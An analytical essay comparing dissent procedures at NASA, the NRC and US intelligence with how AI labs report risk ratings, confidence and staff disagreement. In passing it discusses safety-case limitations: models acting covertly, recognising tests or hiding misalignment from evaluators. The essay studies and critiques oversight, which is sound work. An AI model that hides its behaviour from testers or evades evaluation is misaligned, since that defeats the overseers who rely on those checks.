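The Columbia board recommended a technical authority independent of the shuttle programme, with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) explains that NASA eventually gave its engineering and safety staff reporting lines and funding separate from those of project managers. These staff also guide colleagues through the dissent procedure.

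Under NASA's rules for space flight programmes, a team member who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or raise a formal dissent. If she dissents and time permits, the two sides write a joint document that sets out the agreed facts and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. Representatives of both sides approve the text, so neither can misstate the other's case.

The document goes to the next level of management, with notice to the level above. Managers must record their decision, give it to the dissenter and put it in the project's records. The dissenter can then appeal one level at a time, up to NASA's administrator. In an emergency, the two sides can present their arguments orally and write them down afterwards. The rules bar suppression and retribution, but this part sets no deadline for a decision and doesn't require NASA to publish anything.

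Notifying a second level of management addresses what went wrong before Challenger. A manager can still reject an objection, but can no longer be the last person to know about it. NASA (2020) kept this requirement when it rejected a proposal to let each centre settle its own dissents. It also told the centres to keep a list of dissents and their status. With such a list, an agency can at least count its dissents, which AI labs apparently can't do.

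The same memo changed the name from "dissenting opinion" to "formal dissent", because "opinion" implied that a dissent could rest on something other than data. Requiring data keeps out complaints about taste, but a strict requirement could also keep out a dissent from someone like Boisjoly, who had some evidence but couldn't measure the danger.

Formal dissent can also help managers, because filing a dissent forces somebody to settle the dispute. Hyde and colleagues describe disputes that drag on after a decision because people still strongly disagree but nobody files a formal dissent.

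### The Starliner test

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on its first flight with a crew. Five thrusters failed during the approach, and the capsule temporarily lost the ability to dock. NASA and Boeing then argued for much of the summer about whether the astronauts should return in Starliner. NASA brought the capsule back empty in September, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

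Starliner's engineers got weeks of tests on the ground and NASA chose the cautious option, a better result than in 2003, when Columbia's engineers couldn't get a photograph. But the agency's own investigation found that people who disagreed had a hard time. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes the 312-page report, whose section on organisational problems relied on 66 interviews. Interviewees remembered yelling in meetings, and one said that arguing the opposing side felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Some staff thought they had to show that the capsule was unsafe, instead of Boeing having to show that it was safe. Investigators had criticised the same reversal after Columbia.

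SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) quotes the report's finding that staff saw leaders at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew programme as "dismissive of dissenting views". An interviewee quoted in a Reuters story by Joey Roulette said the teams had no "clear path for conflict resolution". NASA had a written process for this, so either the interviewee didn't know about it or it didn't seem usable in a dispute that also involved a contractor.

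The timing of the dispute may also explain why formal dissent didn't help more. Hyde and colleagues say the process is available once someone has made a decision, but for most of the summer NASA had not decided how to bring the crew home. According to the Space Review, people felt they had to attend every meeting because any meeting could settle the question. AI labs could easily have the same problem if management makes the real decision gradually, over weeks of meetings, and the formal approval only confirms it.

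The official record stayed wrong after the dispute ended. In *Message from Jared Isaacman* (Isaacman, 2026), a letter to staff, NASA's administrator wrote that the agency had not declared a mishap after the flight, although the costs were 100 times the threshold for the most serious category. He said that concern for the programme's reputation had influenced this decision, and that the programme had at first investigated itself. NASA appointed an independent team in February 2025 and corrected the classification a year later.

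NASA's classification of the event mattered because it determines who investigates. The agency's outside safety panel argued that declaring a mishap or a close call soon after docking would have made it much clearer who was responsible for the decision about the crew's return. When AI labs rule out a risk, that decision has similar practical consequences.

Isaacman blamed leaders, including those at the top, for not stepping in to refocus the teams on safety. NASA's written right to dissent didn't stop managers from discouraging people who disagreed. The outcome doesn't show how much that right helped, and neither Isaacman's letter nor the Space Review's account mentions anyone filing a formal dissent over Starliner.

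### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

A National Intelligence Estimate is a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies. Their representatives go through a draft together, and an agency that can't accept a judgement can write an alternative view. This view appears in the estimate under the agency's name, and nobody has to respond to it. An individual analyst who disagrees with her own agency has no equivalent right.

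The agencies wrote the estimate on Iraq's weapons in about three weeks and finished it on 1 October 2002. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with the others about Iraq's nuclear programme, and Air Force intelligence disagreed about Iraq's drones. The classified text included both dissents. On 4 October, a week before Congress voted to authorise the war, the government published a white paper on the same subject.

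The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two texts in its July 2004 report on prewar intelligence. The main differences were these:

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's weapons programmes in general | "We judge that" Iraq has continued them | Iraq has continued them |
| Chemical weapons | Estimates the size of the stockpile, but admits to "little specific information" about it | Gives an estimate without the admission |
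| Drones | The Air Force thinks the new drone is probably for reconnaissance | No mention of the Air Force's view |
| Nuclear weapons | The State Department sees no "compelling case" for a comprehensive programme | "All intelligence experts agree that Iraq is seeking nuclear weapons" |
| Aluminium tubes | The State and Energy departments doubt that they are for enriching uranium | "Some" specialists believe they are probably for conventional weapons |

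The white paper still used "probably" in places and said that specialists disagreed about the tubes. But it didn't say that the sceptics included the Energy Department, which employed the government's leading experts on uranium enrichment. Readers couldn't tell from "some specialists" how many people disagreed or how expert they were. The committee concluded that removing the caveats had "misrepresented their judgments to the public".

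According to the committee, intelligence officials began the white paper months before the estimate existed and later added language from the estimate. The dissents could therefore be left out without anyone deleting them one by one. An AI lab that writes its system card alongside a risk report could lose a dissent in the same way, because nobody is responsible for carrying it from one document to the other.

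Even in the classified text, one objection was hard to find. The State Department's bureau called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but that judgment appeared about 60 pages away from the section that discussed them. A reader could easily have finished that section without learning that anyone doubted the reports.

The public first saw the State Department's main dissent in July 2003, four months after the invasion, when the government declassified the estimate's key judgements. Inspectors later found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme, so the dissenters had been closer to the truth on the subjects they disputed. But no agency had dissented from the judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which was also wrong, and a dissent procedure can't correct a mistaken assumption that everyone shares.

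### What made a difference

These procedures differ most in where the dissent goes and who has to answer it:

| | NRC non-concurrence | NASA formal dissent | 2002 intelligence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can dissent? | Staff who worked on or reviewed the document | Any team member | Agencies |
| Where does the dissent go? | On a form kept with the document | Up the management chain and into project records | Into the text itself |
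| Must anyone reply in writing? | Yes, if the employee asks | Yes | No |
| Does the public see it? | If managers release it, or sometimes on request | NASA's procedure doesn't require it | Not in full until 2003 |

Attaching a dissent to the document it disputes matters because busy officials rarely look for dissents. Before the Challenger launch, the objection was kept separate from the signed recommendation, and only the recommendation reached top officials. The NRC requires a disputed document sent to its commissioners to include the form recording the dissent.

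A written reply makes managers give a reason that others can check, and it shows the dissenter that somebody has understood her. OpenAI promises only to say that it has finished reviewing a safety concern. The State Department's dissent on Iraq did not need a reply to be included in the estimate, but the other agencies never had to explain in writing why they rejected it.

Dissenters need protection from more than retaliation. An employee who holds up a document annoys the people waiting for it, so the NRC's rule against blaming her for delays may matter to her as much as the ban on reprisals. The intelligence agencies protect dissenters by putting an institution's name on the dissent. A lab could similarly let its biology testing team dissent as a team, which would reveal less about who had objected but wouldn't help a tester whose own team had outvoted her.

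All three systems are weakest at getting dissent into the public version. The NRC leaves this largely to managers, NASA's procedure doesn't cover it, and the white paper on Iraq shows what can happen when officials prepare a public text without having to include the dissents. A lab that copied any of these procedures could record every objection and still publish a system card that mentions none of them.

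### Why AI labs are a harder case

An NRC employee usually disputes her agency's finding about another organisation's reactor, whereas an evaluator at an AI lab disputes her employer's finding about its own product. No independent regulator owns the lab's risk assessment or runs its dissent procedure. NASA is a closer comparison because it both managed the Starliner programme and judged whether the capsule was safe. At NASA, support for a programme also distorted the argument about risk.

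NASA's inspector general, an outside safety panel and Congress can examine its records, and the public can request them under the Freedom of Information Act. The act doesn't give the public a right to an AI company's internal files.

Labs also have less time. The Starliner investigation found that the programme was within six months of a planned launch for 41 months out of about five years, and attributed stress, fatigue and lost trust to this. A lab that releases a new model every few weeks is always that close to a launch. If it has 20 working days between releases, the NRC's five days for filing a form would take up a quarter of them before anyone began to reply.

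NASA's emergency route is probably a better model for this pace. An evaluator and the person she disagrees with could present their arguments to management in an hour and write them down within a few days. The lab could also adopt the NRC's rule that someone outside the project must be consulted before a document goes out with an unresolved objection. But with the shorter process, nobody is in a hurry to finish the paperwork once the model is out.

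The company also decides what to publish. It has legitimate secrets to protect, as the intelligence agencies did in 2002, and a dissent about a dangerous capability may contain details that should stay secret. But the government could have published the Air Force's view of the drones in one sentence without revealing how it knew. A lab could usually summarize an evaluator's objection just as briefly and let the evaluator correct the summary before publication, as the NRC lets its staff correct the summary on the form.

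## Ways to publish confidence and disagreement with a finding

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, the company thought its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating and made the change because of uncertainty. Readers had to infer both the likelihood of a disaster and Anthropic's confidence in that estimate from one word. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists state likelihood and confidence separately. AI labs could do the same and also publish how far their experts disagree.

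### What "low" meant in August 2026

A model is misaligned, roughly, if it reasons or acts in ways that a well-informed person would find unethical or contrary to its maker's rules. In a later system card, Anthropic attributed its new rating of "low" to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was not slowing development broadly, so readers could learn little from its behaviour about how much worse "low" was than the previous rating.

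Uncertainty can be a good reason to raise a rating. Suppose a company thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 if its safety arguments are sound and 1 in 20 if they aren't. If it is 99% sure of the arguments, the overall chance is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.15%

If embarrassing incidents reduce the company's confidence in its reasoning to 90%, the chance rises to about 0.6%, although the arguments haven't changed. Someone who sees only the new rating can't tell whether the model is more dangerous or the company trusts its reasoning less. The first calls for stronger safeguards and the second for more testing.

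In the report, Anthropic responded to uncertainty about misalignment by raising the rating. For automated research, according to Mowshowitz, it kept the rating at "low" but expressed less confidence than before. It also wrote that staff had no "consensus on a specific likelihood" of severe harm from automated research, but apparently didn't publish their differing estimates.

The ratings don't seem to have fixed meanings either. Anthropic's misalignment chapter has about three pages of definitions, but Mowshowitz didn't think there was a strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium". The company's scaling policy requires it to assess the remaining risk from each threat, but the rules on what goes in a risk report don't include a rating scale.

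Mowshowitz also noticed that an overall rating of "very low" would have contradicted Anthropic's own analysis. The overall risk is a sum of several risks, so it can't be lower than any one of them, and Anthropic rated one, deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low". Mowshowitz leaned towards "medium" for the total. Without definitions of these ratings, readers can't tell whether he thinks a catastrophe is more likely than Anthropic does or just uses the word differently.

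Undefined ratings are also hard to proofread. In June, Anthropic corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The summary had called alignment risk "low", but a later section called it "very low". On 24 July, Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5 "very low", partly because it had given Fable 5 that rating. Three weeks later, the company switched to "low".

The August report also raised Anthropic's risk rating for February from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, identifies this as the rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's search flagged 1,197 of the transcripts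 as high risk, but all except 62 came from its own teams or deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still raised the rating because it thought that discovering the missing filters made other unknown gaps more likely.

Nobody knew about this gap in February, so it could not have been listed as a caveat. But a confidence level can allow for undiscovered mistakes. "Very low, with moderate confidence, because we have not checked that the filters cover all traffic" would have held up better than "very low".

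### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

Intelligence Community Directive 203, the analytic standard for US intelligence agencies, ties expressions of likelihood to percentages. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, also does this but uses different ranges:

| Expression | US intelligence agencies | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance / exceptionally unlikely | 1–5% | 0–1% |
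| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance / about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Almost certain / virtually certain | 95–99% | 99–100% |

An intelligence analyst would call an event with a 15% chance "very unlikely", while a climate scientist would call it "unlikely". This difference does little harm as long as each organisation publishes the probability range it assigns to each term.

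Both organisations treat confidence as separate from likelihood. Intelligence analysts must explain what their confidence rests on, such as the quality of their sources and the gaps in them. Where appropriate, they also identify developments that would change how uncertain they are. The directive bars them from stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Climate authors base their confidence on how good the evidence is and how far it agrees, so they can tell readers whether they are unsure because there are few studies or because many studies conflict.

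The agencies have used confidence levels to publish a disagreement. In August 2021 they released a summary of their views on the origin of Covid-19. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council thought, with low confidence, that the first human infection most likely came from an animal. One agency thought, with moderate confidence, that it most likely came from a laboratory incident. Analysts at three others couldn't settle on either explanation. Readers could see a majority, a more confident minority and an undecided group, a far better account of dissent than the 2002 white paper on Iraq gave. (The summary apparently broke the agencies' own rule by putting likelihood and confidence in the same sentence.)

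Neither scale is much use for rare catastrophes. Climate scientists would call both 1 in 200 and 1 in 2 million "exceptionally unlikely", but a lab should respond to them very differently. Aviation regulators define an "extremely improbable" failure as roughly one in a billion per flight hour. A lab could use steps of ten, such as 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and specify a time period. It would also have to specify the harm. Anthropic defines misalignment risk as expected harm, which combines how likely a disaster is with how bad it would be, so "low" doesn't translate directly into a probability.

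### What numbers do for readers

In 1951 American intelligence officials agreed to write that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the work, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. His colleagues had approved the phrase, but when he asked what odds they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

In a 2009 experiment, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked a little over 200 volunteers to read sentences from a report by the climate panel and estimate the probabilities its authors had in mind. Their estimates were generally too close to 50%, which made them too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". Letting people consult the official table helped little. Putting the range in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", brought estimates closer to what the authors meant. A 2014 study in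 two dozen countries found the same pattern, and numbers helped there too, though many estimates still fell outside the official ranges.

A lab should therefore put numbers beside the rating, not only in a glossary. This may even benefit the lab. If readers interpret "very low" the way they interpret "very unlikely", they probably think the danger is greater than the lab does.

Replacing a numerical probability with a word loses information. When Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded nearly 900,000 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament into broad categories like those intelligence agencies use, the forecasts became less accurate on average. This is only modest support for numbers in risk reports, because those forecasters soon learned whether they had been right, and people who estimate the chance of a catastrophe rarely do. The usual objection to numbers is that they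 suggest false precision, since "0.3%" looks like a measurement even when it is a guess.

A wide range deals with the objection better. For novel biological and chemical weapons, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic put the chance that a given group attempts to develop one at 1–10%, the chance that the attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon at 5–20% per decade. For one group, these steps multiply to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500:

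0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000005

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002

With ten such groups, the range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which matches Mowshowitz's figures for a decade. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, so the estimate is clearly imprecise. A reader can also dispute a particular step, as Mowshowitz does when he says the estimated chance of use is far too low.

### Confidence in a safety case

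Anthropic's August chapter on misalignment is organized as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, with eight main claims and many smaller ones supporting them. One main claim is that severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". The four arguments for it each conclude only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak arguments can make a strong one if they are independent, but these partly rest on the same foundation. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if models were good at hiding what they do.

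Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined how to attach a confidence level to this kind of argument. Their example was a case that a model lacked the ability to help with serious cyberattacks. They applied Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering in which authors break the main claim into smaller ones until each rests directly on evidence. Someone can then estimate how likely each of the smallest claims is to be true and combine the estimates. If a conclusion needs four independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all four hold is

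0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

Someone who reads the four claims separately would probably feel surer than that.

Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce trustworthy numbers, but the attempt improved the argument. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they had language models play a panel of experts who answer in several rounds. A lab that used this method would rely on AI to judge an argument about AI, which is also a weakness of Claude's review of Anthropic's report. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA were more sceptical in 2017, after finding that earlier methods of calculating confidence could give implausible answers. A lab should probably use such calculations to find weak points and not publish the result as a probability of safety.

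Barrett and colleagues also proposed a way to decide which "defeaters" to investigate first. A defeater is a specific reason why an argument might fail. Engineers distinguish three types, and a rule-out could face all of them:

- The conclusion is false, for example because a colleague has already seen the model do the job.
- The evidence is bad, for example because the test software was broken.
- The evidence is good but doesn't support the conclusion.

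An evaluator who accepts every score but thinks the rule-out is too strong has a defeater of the last type. Most reporting channels have no obvious place for her objection, but it can go on a list of defeaters. The authors must then answer it with reasons or leave it on the list as a remaining doubt.

Anthropic's August report comes close to this with a list of four limitations. It is fairly easy to match them to the claims they threaten:

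| Limitation Anthropic lists | Claim most at risk |
|---|---|
| Models may be better at acting covertly than staff believe | Models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities |
| Abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow | Experience with earlier models is a guide to new ones |
| Models may recognise tests more often than staff believe | Alignment tests would reveal widespread misalignment |
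| Misalignment that appears only in certain situations may be harder to find, and more harmful, than staff expect | The expected harm from such misalignment is low |

A full defeater list would also show who raised each point, what staff did about it and what would settle it. Counting the closed entries isn't enough, because even if staff have closed 11 of 12, the remaining one may still defeat the argument.

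A safety case from military aviation shows why the open entries need to be published along with the finding. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that the contractor who wrote most of the aircraft's safety case had recorded a large share of the hazards as open or unclassified, but had not told its customer how many when it presented the work as finished.

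### Collecting estimates from experts

Structured expert elicitation collects several people's estimates without letting the most senior person set the answer. In a common version, each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, with reasons. A facilitator shows the group all the answers without names. The experts discuss why their answers differ and then answer again in private. The facilitator combines the second set of answers and keeps both sets.

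The climate panel's guidance for authors warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggests that authors write down their own assessments before discussing them. The US nuclear regulator's method for estimating earthquake hazards at reactor sites goes further. It is designed to represent the range of defensible expert views instead of producing a consensus. This approach might have helped with Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, whose authors couldn't agree on a probability but could have published their separate estimates.

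In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute elicited forecasts of AI risk from 46 biosecurity experts and 22 skilled forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a difficult troubleshooting test. Most of the experts didn't expect AI to do that until after 2030, but a model already had by the time the study came out.

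The experts were badly wrong about the pace of AI progress, but they had also estimated how much the risk would rise if they were wrong. Readers could therefore update the finding without a new study, which they could not have done with only a rating of "low".

METR's doubts about whether staff can make accurate estimates apply here too. A lab could check their accuracy by including questions it can soon answer, such as the model's score on a test scheduled for the following week. Staff who do well on those questions may still be wrong about catastrophes, but the lab could give less weight to people who are wildly overconfident.

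The extra work would be small compared with what a risk report already takes. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the pilot took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. Asking some of them to rate their confidence in a finding as a number and give a reason might add a few days.

### A model entry

The invented survey in which eleven staff answered 5% and five answered 40% could be summarised truthfully as "none of the 16 thought it likely". A published entry could instead look like this, with the other details also invented:

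| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | What is the chance that this model could do a junior researcher's whole job within three months? |
| People asked | 20, drawn at random from the 40 who had used the model for at least 20 hours; 16 answered |
| Answers | 5% (eleven people), 40% (five people) |
| Median and mean | 5% and 16% |
| Middle half of the answers | 5% to 40% |
| Reasons given by the worried | Four had seen the model finish week-long projects with custom tools; one thought the official tests were too short |
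| Authors' reply | Those projects had unusually clear instructions; we will test ten ordinary ones by 1 March |
| Finding | Probably below the threshold; low confidence |
| What would change it | Success on four of the ten projects |

The median and the mean can both mislead. The median is 5%, and it would still be 5% if the five worried people had said 95%. The mean is 16%, but nobody gave an answer near that. Forecasters often take the geometric mean of the odds instead, which gives about 10%. A lab that published only one summary could choose whichever suited it, so the entry needs to include the individual answers.

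The gap between 5% and 40% also suggests that the two groups had seen different evidence. The difference here was the custom tools, and the authors plan a test in response. If they discussed this with all 16 people and asked again, some estimates would probably fall and others rise. Surveying everyone again and publishing both rounds would avoid the problems with the Opus 4.6 survey.

Parts of this entry already exist. The Opus 4.6 system card included the original split, and METR has asked for finer answer options. In August 2026 Anthropic also published something close to a trigger for changing its finding on automated research. In its CoBench test, models diagnose the causes of problems that its staff solved in the past. Mowshowitz reports that the company associates a score of about 85% with a model that could fully replace its research staff. Its best internal model, Model 2, scored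 62.8%. Readers can now compare future scores with the 85% figure and object if the company raises it.

Managers could still get the answer they want by choosing whom to ask. Suppose 10 of 40 qualified staff are worried. A manager who picks 16 respondents could leave out all 10, but a random draw of 16 would do so only about 0.2% of the time. A lab should publish how it chose people and how many didn't reply, and could let an outside reviewer make the draw.

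### Protecting the people who answer

In a group of 16, colleagues may be able to guess who answered 40%. Guessing is easier if the answers are broken down by team, especially if only one person from the biology team took part. To make it harder, a lab can publish results only for the whole group and have an outsider collect the answers. Respondents' reasons are harder to disguise than their numbers because they often depend on what a particular person has seen, so the lab could publish a paraphrase that the respondent has approved.

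Randomised response gives stronger protection. Each person privately tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully whether she puts the chance above, say, 20%, and if it lands tails, she says yes whatever she thinks. A "yes" reveals little about her, but the lab can estimate the number of worried people by doubling the yeses and subtracting the number of people asked. With 16 people, five of them worried, this estimate is typically off by about three, which makes it almost useless. With 200 people, 62 of them worried, it is typically off by about 12. Anthropic's unredacted risk reports already go to at least 200 people.

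Even anonymous staff may soften their answers if they expect to read them in the news, particularly if they own shares in the company. A lab could measure this by telling a random half of its respondents that it will publish the results and the other half that it won't. If the first group gives much lower risk estimates, readers should treat published surveys with caution. The lab couldn't publish the second group's results, but it could still report the size of the difference.

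Lawyers will object that a published estimate of 40% could be used against the company in court, but a private estimate can also come out in a lawsuit, and without the authors' reply beside it. Rep. Casar's office has already asked Anthropic whether anyone warned it before its 2026 security incidents, and a company that had published its staff's doubts could point to them. US courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a company's later repairs to prove that it was negligent, because allowing it would discourage repairs. Legislators could reduce the legal risk further by writing a similar rule for published dissents. That would remove part of the reason to suppress them, but it would also make it harder for injured people to show that the company knew of a danger.

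### Minority reports

A survey can show how many people disagree, but it leaves little room for detailed arguments. An evaluator who wants to make a detailed argument could write a minority report of a page or two, which the lab would publish with the finding and a reply. Security staff could remove dangerous details as long as they marked each cut. To avoid publishing every minor complaint, the lab could require each report to have the support of two or three qualified colleagues.

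Signed dissents are more convincing because readers can judge the author's expertise, but a junior employee may not want to risk her reputation by signing one. She could ask her team to sign it, or stay anonymous and let an outside reviewer confirm that she worked on the tests. Labs have little experience with either. Bowman and colleagues published a signed internal review with their pilot report, but both reviewers agreed with the report's conclusion.

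Anthropic already collects most of the material it would need, since its scaling policy requires internal criticism of each risk report. When the company commissions a full outside review, it asks the reviewers to publish any disagreement with its key claims, along with their reasons. It could ask the same of its internal critics.

In the meantime, outsiders have published the clearest disagreement with the August report, in two METR reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight, since they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions. For METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers had extensive access to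 other private data.

In the November review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But it thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation. Anthropic had said its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Because METR assessed the danger separately from whether the threshold had been crossed, a reader can accept that the models were safe and still ask whether the warning came late. But "plausible", like "low", is vague. It could mean 10% or 40%, and a company deciding whether to act on an early warning would want to know which.
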